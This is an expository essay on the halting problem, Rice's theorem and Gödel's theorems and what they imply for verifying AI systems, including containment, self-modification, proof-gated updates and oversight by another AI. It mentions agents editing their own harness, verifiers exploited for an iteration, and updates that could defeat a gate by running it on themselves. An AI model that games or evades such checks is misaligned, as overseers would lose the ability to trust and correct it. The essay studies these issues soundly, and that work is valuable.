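# Verifying programs that no general algorithm can verify, and what this means for AI systems

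## What undecidability says about checking programs

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which states exactly what the program must do or avoid. For a sorting routine, the specification might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Engineers take on the work of writing proofs for some compilers and aircraft software because a proof covers every input, while testing covers only some.

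Logicians proved before electronic computers existed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The same is true of nearly every other question about what programs do. Yet people regularly prove such things about particular programs, and software checks their proofs. Now that people want guarantees about AI systems, they use this limit as a premise in arguments that contradict one another. Some argue that nobody can ever verify an AI system, others that human insight must exceed anything an algorithm can do, and others that the limit hardly matters because only programs built for checking need checking. Judging any of these arguments requires a fairly exact understanding of what the theorems rule out.

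### The halting problem

A decision procedure is an algorithm that stops with the correct yes or no answer for every input in a stated class. A question about a class of programs is undecidable if no decision procedure for it exists. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program will eventually stop when run on that input. The class here is all programs in a general-purpose programming language, with no limit on time or memory.

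The proof is short. Suppose someone has written a decision procedure `halts(p, x)`, which returns yes if program `p` stops on input `x` and no if it runs forever. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program, or to itself. Now write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts(contrary, contrary)` gives the wrong answer. If it returns yes, `contrary` loops forever. If it returns no, `contrary` stops at once. By assumption `halts` always returns one or the other, so it is wrong about at least one program. This holds for any programming language, however fast the hardware is and however cleverly `halts` is written.

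Textbooks usually credit this argument to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found neither the problem nor the proof in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no algorithm can decide whether any given machine ever prints a given symbol, a question that converts easily into the halting problem. The self-referential argument is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

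### Rice's theorem

Users may want to know more about a program than whether it stops, and Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost all the other things they might ask. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, either both have it or both lack it. Returning the square of the input is a semantic property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not. Stopping within a thousand steps is not semantic either, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. By Rice's theorem, for every non-trivial semantic property, no decision procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has it.

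The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a decision procedure for the property into one for halting. Take the squaring property and suppose that `squares(p)` decides it. To find out whether some program `a` stops on input `i`, write a new program, without running it:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n * n
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` returns the square of whatever it receives, and `squares(t)` returns yes. If `a` runs forever on `i`, then `t` never reaches its second line, and `squares(t)` returns no. So `squares` would settle the halting problem, which nothing can. Any other non-trivial semantic property yields to the same construction, with a program that has the property in place of the squaring line. (This assumes that a program which never stops lacks the property. If it has it, apply the argument to the opposite property.)

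The theorem covers questions such as whether a program ever outputs a forbidden value, whether it agrees with a reference program on every input, and whether it can hang. According to *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs* (2018), verification is undecidable even for programs that do nothing to natural numbers except add one, subtract one and test for equality. The same paper identifies a class of "coherent" programs for which verification is decidable. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) add in *Software is Infrastructure* that halting is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers in. A question that is undecidable for one class of programs may therefore be decidable for a narrower class. Total languages make use of this by accepting only programs that are guaranteed to halt.

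### One algorithm for all programs, or one for each

The theorem denies that there is an algorithm *A* such that, for every program *p*, *A* is right about *p*. It is easy to hear this as something else, namely that there is a program *p* such that every algorithm is wrong about *p*. The order of "there is" and "every" makes all the difference:

- True: there is no *A* such that for all *p*, *A* is right about *p*.
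- False: there is a *p* such that for all *A*, *A* is wrong about *p*.

For any single program and input, some algorithm correctly decides whether the program halts. The program either halts on that input or it does not. Of two algorithms that ignore what they receive, one always printing "halts" and the other always printing "does not halt", one must be right about this program, even if nobody knows which. The same argument works for any finite collection of program-input pairs, with a table of answers in place of a single one. An infinite class needs a general method because no finite table can list all its answers.

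Letters in *The Computer Journal* in 1965 debated a similar point. Christopher Strachey published a five-line version of the halting proof and concluded that the function that maps each program to whether it terminates "cannot exist". H. G. ApSimon replied that it plainly does. Each program either terminates or doesn't, and that fixes the function's value, whether or not anyone can determine it. The contradiction shows only that no program computes the function. The blogger egdaylight, who quotes the letters at length, rightly sides with ApSimon.

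The program `contrary` defeats only the particular `halts` inside it. Anyone who knows that this `halts` always returns an answer can run it on `contrary` and conclude the opposite of what it returns. One could also patch `halts` to give the right answer for `contrary`, but the patched procedure would have a new contrary program, and so on without end. So although every procedure fails on some program, no single program defeats every procedure. Rice (1953) made this point in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, directly after stating that no general method exists: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

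For any particular program, one of two constant answers is correct, but someone checking the program still has to find out which. That takes evidence, ideally a proof, and a proof may not be available. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the extended text of a conference talk, describes a program that lists the consequences of the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those same axioms cannot prove that it does. This result concerns one program and one set of axioms, whereas undecidability means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program in an infinite class.

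### Sound, complete, terminating

A verifier for a given property is an algorithm that takes a program and may or may not certify that the program has the property. The verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. It is terminating if it always stops with some output, even if that output is "don't know". A verifier that was sound, complete and terminating would decide the property, because any program it failed to certify would lack the property. No algorithm can decide an undecidable property, so anyone designing a verifier for one must choose which of the three to give up.

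For the property "stops on input 0", giving up any one of them is enough:

| Verifier | Sound | Complete | Terminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs "don't know" for every program | yes | no | yes |
| Certifies every program | no | yes | yes |
| Runs the program on 0 and certifies it if it stops | yes | yes | no |

Working tools resemble these caricatures. The type checkers built into many programming languages aim to be sound and terminating, so they reject some harmless programs. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a small function that applies its argument to itself. A test suite that runs for at most an hour and passes every program in which it finds no fault is terminating. It is also complete if the tests are correct, but it is unsound if it misses a fault. Bernardi and colleagues also describe mixtures of these types, in which an analyser's designers make specific, well-defined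 unsound choices so that it can handle large programs.

Users of verifiers that aim for soundness encounter their incompleteness in ordinary use. Christakis, Leino and colleagues list timeouts and spurious warnings about correct code as two of its forms. A verifier that is sound in theory can also have bugs in its implementation that make it unsound. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) report that people have found soundness bugs in both the verifier and the compiler for Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. They address this by proving the tools correct for a subset of the language.

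The last row of the table depends on the fact that running a program can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever. Even after a billion steps, it might stop on the next one. No other procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever without also wrongly confirming it for some that halt. Suppose such a procedure existed, and run it alongside the program being checked. If the program halts, we eventually see it stop, and if it doesn't, the procedure eventually confirms that. Together they would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore no verifier for "never stops" is both sound and complete, even if it may run forever on the cases it cannot certify.

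Many safety requirements are of this harder kind. "Never outputs a forbidden value" resembles "never stops" because a run can reveal a violation, but no run, however long, can show that none will come. A sound verifier for such a requirement, applied to all programs in a general-purpose language, will fail to certify some compliant programs.

Halting is decidable in principle on real computers, because their memory is finite. A deterministic program running without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. In the worst case, though, checking this way is impractical, since a million bits of memory allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about three hundred thousand digits. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* also sketches a time-limited version of the halting proof, in which the program built to contradict the checker loops for *n*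 steps rather than forever. It concludes that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops within *n* steps appreciably faster than by running it for *n* steps.

### Deciding, finding and checking

So far the verifier has had only the program to work with. It can do more if it also receives a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simple algorithm check a claim about one program. For the claim that a program stops on input 0, the certificate can be a number of steps. If the number is 5,000, the verifier runs the program on input 0 for 5,000 steps and checks whether it has stopped. This check always finishes, and it rejects the certificate if the program is still running.

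A formal proof is the most general sort of certificate. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle let people write proofs in an exact language and then check them step by step. A proof is finite, and each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of rules, so the checker always finishes, whether or not the proof is valid. Finding a proof is harder. A computer can generate every possible text in order of length and check each one, which will find a proof if one exists but run forever if none does. Deciding is harder still, because it requires a correct answer in every case, including those where no proof exists. The halting theorem rules out deciding but not checking, and finding a proof remains a matter of luck, skill and computing time.

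*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes a related distinction precise by comparing two kinds of tool, both of which must always stop. An analyser receives a program and must produce a true statement about it from a given set, for instance "the output lies between 1 and 5". A verifier receives a program and a statement, and returns "true" or "don't know". By Rice's theorem, if the set consists of statements about input-output behaviour, neither tool can be both sound and complete unless each statement holds of all programs or of none.

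With a finite stock of statements, any reasonable verifier can be turned into an equally strong analyser that tries each statement in turn and keeps the strongest one the verifier confirms. This can fail when the stock is infinite. Take the statements "stops on input 0 within *n* steps", one for each number *n*, together with an empty statement that is true of every program. A verifier can check each of the numbered statements by running the program for *n* steps, and it never misses a true one. (Rice's theorem does not apply, because the number of steps is not a semantic property.) An equally strong analyser would have to return the smallest correct *n* for a program that stops and the empty statement for a program that does not. No such analyser exists, because it would decide the halting problem. Cousot and colleagues word their theorem as if it covered every infinite stock, but it does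 not cover an infinite stock of statements that are all true of every program. Their example still shows that no general method turns the ability to check statements into the ability to find them.

### A small loop

Here is a program that takes any whole number *n*:

```
x = n
while x > 0:
    x = x - 2
```

Running the loop for the first million values of *n* can't show that it stops for every *n*, because infinitely many values remain untried. The usual way to prove that it stops is to find a ranking function, which Urban's *Termination Analysis* defines as a function from the states of a program into a well-ordered set, such that its value strictly decreases with every step. A value in a well-ordered set, such as the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), can't decrease forever, so the loop must stop. For this loop, the function can be max(x, 0), which is x, or 0 if x is negative.

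The check must confirm that the value is always a natural number, which is clear from the formula, and that each pass through the loop lowers it. The body runs only when x is at least 1, so the second condition is that max(x − 2, 0) < x whenever x ≥ 1. This holds because the value falls from 1 to 0 if x is 1, and from x to x − 2 if x is 2 or more. This proof does not depend on *n* or the number of passes, so it covers infinitely many runs. Standard software confirms inequalities of this kind automatically.

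The function was also easy to find here, and for loops of this type a computer can find it. Ben-Amram describes the known result in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*. When linear inequalities describe the loop and its variables range over the rational numbers, an algorithm can find a linear ranking function, if one exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the loop. Some loops stop but have no linear ranking function, so this method can't prove that they stop.

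If the loop tests `x ≠ 0` instead of `x > 0` and x starts at 7, x takes the values 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, and the loop never stops. Running the program can't prove this, but an invariant can. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "x is odd". It is true at the start, subtracting 2 preserves it, and 0 is not odd, so x never reaches 0. Many non-halting programs have certificates as simple as this one, but the theorem rules out a reliable, checkable system of certificates that covers all of them.

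For programs of realistic size, somebody has to write the invariants. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) traces this to Rice's theorem, which implies that no prover can be automatic for all programs. Users therefore have to help, typically by writing an invariant for each loop whose number of iterations is not fixed in advance. Non-experts find these invariants difficult to write.

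Language models have had trouble proving their correct verdicts about whether programs stop. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave several models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 round of an international competition for verification tools. The models had to judge whether each program stops on all inputs. If they answered no, they also had to supply a witness, a graph describing an infinite run, which a separate tool can typically check in under a second. OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly always right. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that do not. But only 41.4% of its correct verdicts of non-termination came with a valid witness, compared with 40.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so formatting does not explain its invalid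 witnesses. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results describe the models of 2025. Under the competition's scoring rules, a tool loses 32 points for wrongly claiming that a program stops. A correct verdict of non-termination with an invalid witness scores zero, the same as answering "unknown".

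## The view that undecidability rules out verified AI

Formal verification has succeeded mostly on programs that engineers kept simple. Those who think that undecidability rules out verified AI answer that an AI kept simple in this way would not be general. A system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must take in the state of the world and carry out whatever computations the problem needs, and nobody can list those computations beforehand. On this view, such a system belongs to the unrestricted class of programs for which Rice's theorem rules out a decision procedure, and better verification tools would not help because the theorem covers every possible tool.

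### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave the best-known version of the argument. They define a function `Harm(R, D)` that returns true if running program `R` on input `D` harms humans, and a function `Control(R, D)` that blocks the run if `Harm` returns true and permits it otherwise. Computing `Harm` is what they call the harming problem. To show that it is undecidable, they use this program, whose inputs are a Turing machine `T` (an idealised computer) and an input `I` for it:

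```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Running `T` cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. `HarmHumans` does harm and then finishes. So `HaltHarm` does harm if and only if `T` stops on `I`, and a correct `Harm` would decide the halting problem. The proof uses the reduction behind Rice's theorem, with `HarmHumans` in place of the squaring line.

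So far, `R` stands for any program. To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on any input. The superintelligent program's possible inputs include everything that such a machine can run, and its language contains `HarmHumans`. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

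This assumption answers the objection that a superintelligence would be only one program, because a single program is enough for undecidability if its inputs are unlimited. For example, `HaltHarm` is only two lines long, but no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm.

However, the assumption concerns what the program can compute, while the conclusion concerns what it will do. Take an interpreter that runs any program on any input, shows the result on a screen and never calls `HarmHumans`. It satisfies the whole assumption, yet `Harm` is false for it on every input, as anyone can see by reading its code. `HaltHarm` is undecidable because the end of an arbitrary computation triggers the harmful routine. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues would also have to assume that its arbitrary computations can trigger harmful acts in the same way.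 They hold that deciding whether a run does harm requires simulating it, but the invariant of an endless loop proves a fact about a run that no simulation could finish.

`Control` must also permit every harmless run, which is more than preventing harm requires. A cruder control could block any program whose text contains a call to `HarmHumans`. It would stop every harmful run of `HaltHarm`, and the only harmless runs of that program it would block are useless ones that get stuck before reaching the call. Real programs do not label harm this way, which is a serious problem, but it is a problem of writing the specification. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods exist and that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They do not distinguish between approving harmful systems and refusing harmless ones, and a sound verifier makes only the second kind of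 error.

### Particular programs and arbitrary subroutines

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within two months with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Much as Rice himself had noted, the response objects that his theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In a forum thread titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, one of the response's writers added that this kind of argument from undecidability "proves too much", since it would mean that nobody can show any property of any program.

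That is a good answer to anyone who argues from the undecidability of the harming problem alone. It does not refute the assumption about universal programs, which CSER answers separately by saying that builders could engineer an AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people could in principle carry out any program, but they choose what to carry out for reasons, and hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle. CSER grants that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

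A natural objection is that a general agent writes new code, runs it, and may rewrite itself. Such agents exist. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that runs code it has written and edits its own harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own codebases. An AI that never ran unfamiliar code would be a poor programmer, so builders have a strong reason not to follow CSER's suggestion.

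Another option is to let the agent run arbitrary code and limit what the code can affect. *Infinity Machine* runs each piece of the agent's code in a fresh container with a read-only file system and, by default, no network. A fixed core, the kernel, grades the results in a separate container and rejects any edit to itself. Proving that the agent's code cannot reach the network would require a proof about the container, which does not change, but not about the code inside. The same reasoning applies to the interpreter that can run anything but never calls `HarmHumans`.

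A container protects only against what it blocks, and harm can still come through the channels it leaves open, because people read the output and act on it. The safeguards can also fail. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of the verifiers its operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them, and it describes engineering safeguards without proving that they work.

### Finite machines

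Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out every way of verifying that an AGI is aligned. For systems with unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He argues that any formal system suitable for reasoning about an AGI must include the arithmetic of the natural numbers. Gödel's theorem implies that such a formal system, if consistent, cannot prove some true statements, so an AGI might be safe without the formal system being able to prove it.

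Gödel's theorem guarantees that some true statements lack proofs. "This AI is safe" might be one of them, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. Ordinary program proofs use the arithmetic that the theorem applies to, and many of them are short.

For finite machines, he turns to a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. He uses it against a proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) to build AI systems so that they always halt. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the logic of "every object", "some object", "and", "or" and "not". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with stated relations between them, such as a record of what each memory cell holds at each moment of a run.

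The proof encodes computations as structures. For any Turing machine *M*, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of *M*: the moments come in order, the first has the right starting state, each later one follows from the one before by *M*'s rules, and *M* halts at some moment. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if *M* halts. If *M* runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed exactly the sentences true in all finite structures would eventually list that negation, which would confirm that *M* never halts. No sound procedure can do this for every machine that runs forever.

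Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed finite structure. He argues that this is not enough, because an AGI that modifies itself might end up in any finite configuration, and certifying a safety property for all of them is undecidable.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. People can still often prove that a particular sentence does, so it is a mistake to infer from the theorem that a particular property can't be verified. For example, if a relation arranges the objects of a nonempty finite structure in a single line, then some object comes first, since otherwise one could go on finding earlier objects forever. This short proof covers infinitely many structures. A safety property could likewise be provable across all hardware configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem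 gives no reason to expect otherwise.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that a finite problem can still be intractably large. Chess has about 10^44 positions by his figure, too many for any monitor to examine. But we can prove that a bishop never leaves the colour of square it starts on without examining each position, because every diagonal move preserves the colour. As he notes, his theorem about fixed finite structures is a worst-case result, so it shows that some specifications are intractable, not that all of them are.

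### Querying a system and reading it

The "semantic" barrier, one of two that Agarwal (2026) combines in *No Certificate for Alignment*, is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. Verification is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. For ordinary feedforward networks it is NP-hard, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to them. The remaining argument for those systems concerns how much computation verification takes in the worst case.

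Agarwal's "statistical" barrier is supposed to hold however much computing power the verifier has. A fast verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs, and another system could give the same outputs on all of them but misbehave on other inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never queries an input there cannot tell the aligned one from the misaligned one.

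But Agarwal's definition of a verifier gives it the system itself, including θ, so it can compare θ with 0.05 without making any queries. Even a verifier limited to queries could try *x* = 0.05, where the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal also proves that *n* queries always leave a range of aligned thresholds, at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, that a sound verifier must reject. That proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries.

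The barrier applies to testers who see only outputs and have no simple formula to guide them, and people who evaluate AI systems are usually in this position. Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result, that for any verifier that looks at finitely many outputs at each stage, there is a changing system that passes every time and is unsafe throughout. A proof about a system's internals can certify it for inputs nobody has tried, which tests alone cannot do.

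Agarwal's own experiment is an example. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs, then applied interval bound propagation, which calculates layer by layer a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a box. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for larger ones. Each certified box contains infinitely many points, which the method covered without checking them one by one. Agarwal attributes the failure on the full region to the barrier, but a simpler explanation is that the calculated ranges were too wide, or that the property was false there, since the network had only 95% accuracy on a test grid.

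*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) draws on Agarwal and on Alfonseca and colleagues. Großmann gives several reasons for claiming that alignment is not solvable. Computational limits are one, but others, such as training on imperfect proxies for what people want, do not depend on undecidability. Großmann concedes that the verification results are worst-case and do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

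Großmann still thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate, because a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases too. This argument mixes two meanings of "general". A guarantee about one system must hold for the worst inputs that system could meet, but it can come from a method that would fail on other systems. The undecidability results concern methods that would work on every system anyone could write, and someone who wants to deploy one system does not need such a method.

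### Systems that change themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule Φ that takes a program's text and returns the text of its next version. A program has the same status as its next version if both have a safety property *P* or both lack it. He proves that no algorithm can tell for every program whether this is the case, by applying Rice's theorem to the property of having the same status as the next version. The theorem applies only if Φ is "*P*-disruptive", which requires, among other things, that Φ turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

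He concludes from this that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. His own example of a disruptive rule is a counterexample. There, *P* is the property of returning an output on every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that returns no output except possibly on input 0, so no successor has *P*. For any safe program, an algorithm can therefore answer "the next version will be unsafe" and be right. The undecidability in his theorem comes from not knowing whether the present program is safe.

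His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Let *P* be "returns 0 on input 0", and let the new version run the old one on input 1 before it returns anything. The new version has *P* only if the old one stops on input 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every program with *P*. But this is again a result about every program to which the rule might apply, whereas a builder needs to know about the successors of one starting program.

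Gumbau Mezquita claims that a system's safety can be certified to last only if its behaviour has stopped changing. One counterexample is a program that returns a positive number on every input, with each new version returning one more than the last. Its behaviour changes with every version, but it is easy to prove that its outputs will always be positive. He would presumably reply that an AGI would not be limited to such a simple rule. He defines "general" partly as capable of unrestricted self-modification, which makes his claim nearly true by definition. Whether an AI needs unrestricted self-modification to be useful is a separate question, which no theorem about computability settles.

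### Changes that need a proof

Suppose a system may replace itself only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the specification and leaves the checker in place. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too. Each change preserves the invariant "the current version meets the specification", just as each pass through a loop preserved "x is odd". If a proposed replacement has no valid proof, the old version keeps running, so the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply.

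He considers this arrangement and objects that checking each new version comes with no general guarantee of correctness. But a sound checker never accepts an unsafe version, which is the guarantee that matters for safety, though it may fail to accept some safe ones.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that decide whether a proposed update is a real improvement. They checked their main theorems in Lean. No gate that always stops can be both sound and complete, because an update can do to the gate what `contrary` does to `halts`. It can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that requires a proof can be sound, but it is incomplete and misses infinitely many real improvements. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Proving that an update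 is an improvement therefore includes proving that the old program never outputs 1 on that input, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that form. The theorem doesn't show how many of the missed improvements anyone would want.

A gate also protects only what its specification covers. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that a gate judges by a timed benchmark. The first version of the system solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to score on any. Each update speeds up the system on one task enough to score, but leaves it unable to solve another. After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Every proof that an update raised the timed score would be valid. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating the system with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

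A further difficulty arises if the system may change the checker itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. According to *Goedel Machines*, it may also modify its own axioms. Before handing over to a successor that acts on its own proofs, such a system needs assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable here, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that it can already prove, so it cannot establish its own soundness in general. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded from this in 2013 that an agent can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own, so a line of such agents would reason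 with weaker and weaker logics.

A fixed checker avoids this decline. Each change needs a proof in the same logic, and the people who install the checker, rather than the system, judge that the logic is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly finds that the problem is easier if a machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. The drawback is that the system can never upgrade its own standards of proof.

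A proof requirement therefore answers the objection that self-modification makes lasting certification impossible, but only if someone can supply the proofs. The self-editing coding agents that Wang and colleagues describe do not supply them, and the methods for developing these agents favour changes that score higher on software benchmarks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard between proof and benchmark scores, which is to accept a change if it passes a statistical test and to limit the total risk of error over all changes. For example, to keep the chance of ever accepting a non-improving change below 5%, one could allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second, and half as much on each later test as on the one before. The bound holds only if the tests are valid, and it covers only the objective that they measure.

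### Supervision by another AI

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple checker can certify an AGI, using a second AGI to supervise it only moves the problem to the supervisor. A supervisor weaker than the system can observe only part of its behaviour, so the system can change in ways that the supervisor misses. A supervisor strong enough to observe everything is itself a self-modifying AGI and needs its own supervisor. Adding more supervisors therefore always leaves the last one uncertified.

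Proof checkers are a counterexample. A checker can be far simpler than the programs whose proofs it checks, it doesn't need to modify itself, and its verdict can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a weaker supervisor must judge from a limited sample of behaviour, which is true of a tester but not of a proof checker. The final supervisor in the chain can therefore be a small, unchanging program that people can examine themselves.

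His argument is stronger against the oversight methods he names, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The judge usually has to weigh arguments without a formal proof to check. If the judge is another trained model, its reliability is as much in question as the debaters'. This does not show that debate fails, but it does mean that the verdict is only evidence for a conclusion and does not prove it.

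### No universal certifier of finished systems

The theorems show that no algorithm can take any finished program and always give a correct verdict, within a finite time, on whether it is safe. Using AI systems to judge the programs does not help, because they are programs too. Randomness does not help either, as Moser and colleagues show for their gates. If a gate flips coins, always stops and errs with probability at most one third, then an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and adopt the more probable verdict. That program would always be right, which the theorems rule out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to construct the program that defeats it, but that program still exists.

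The theorems do not apply to an office that may refuse to certify a program. Such an office can demand a proof with each program and reject any program whose proof is missing or wrong, though it will then reject some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita writes that whether a deployed system ever falls into the gap he describes is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour". A proof could settle that question for some systems. Moser and colleagues point out that the theorems also do not limit an office that consults people, because in their model a gate that relies on human judgement is not an algorithm.

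## The view that human insight goes beyond any algorithm

Some philosophers and mathematicians believe that human mathematical understanding goes beyond what any algorithm can do, and that the incompleteness theorems Kurt Gödel published in 1931 prove it. If they are right, people might be able to verify programs that no algorithm can.

### Gödel's theorems in terms of programs

The theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check any proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem is that every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement it can neither prove nor refute. The second is that no such system can prove its own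 consistency.

Both results have close counterparts for programs. Take a formal system *F* that includes Peano arithmetic, and write this program:

```
searcher(p):
    for each text t, in order of length:
        if t is a proof in F that p never stops on input p:
            stop
```

Suppose that *F* is sound about halting, meaning that whenever it proves that a program never stops, the program never does. If `searcher` stopped when run on its own text, it would have found a proof in *F* that it never stops, and *F* would be unsound. So it runs forever, and *F* contains no proof that it does. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, notes that this version of the first theorem is a variant of the usual halting argument. The earlier result showed that no sound verifier confirms every case of non-halting. This version also identifies a program that *F* misses. Anyone who knows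 that *F* is sound also knows that this program never stops.

If *F* is consistent, it never proves that a program runs forever when the program in fact stops. *F* could also prove that such a program stops, by writing out its finite run, and so would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out inside *F*, so *F* can prove "if *F* is consistent, then `searcher` never stops on its own text". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove that `searcher` never stops on its own text, which a consistent *F* cannot do. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

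### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, which we can write down as rules and axioms, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a formula that it cannot produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

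The machine's builder could add the missing formula as an axiom, but the improved machine would be missing another one. The builder could also add an operation that supplies such formulas forever. Lucas answers that a finite rule must generate these formulas, and that a mind can take this rule into account and find a formula that the machine still misses.

Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins in this way defeats only one machine, while another machine might have answered correctly. Lucas replies that mechanism, the view he attacks, requires a single machine that matches the mind. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist proposes a definite machine and Lucas finds something it cannot do. If he can do this for any machine the mechanist proposes, he doesn't need to beat them all at once.

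That is a fair answer to Turing, but Lucas needs more than Gödel's method to win the game. He must also know that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the formula it supposedly cannot prove. Lucas accepts this and writes that "at best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are".

### Knowing that a system is consistent

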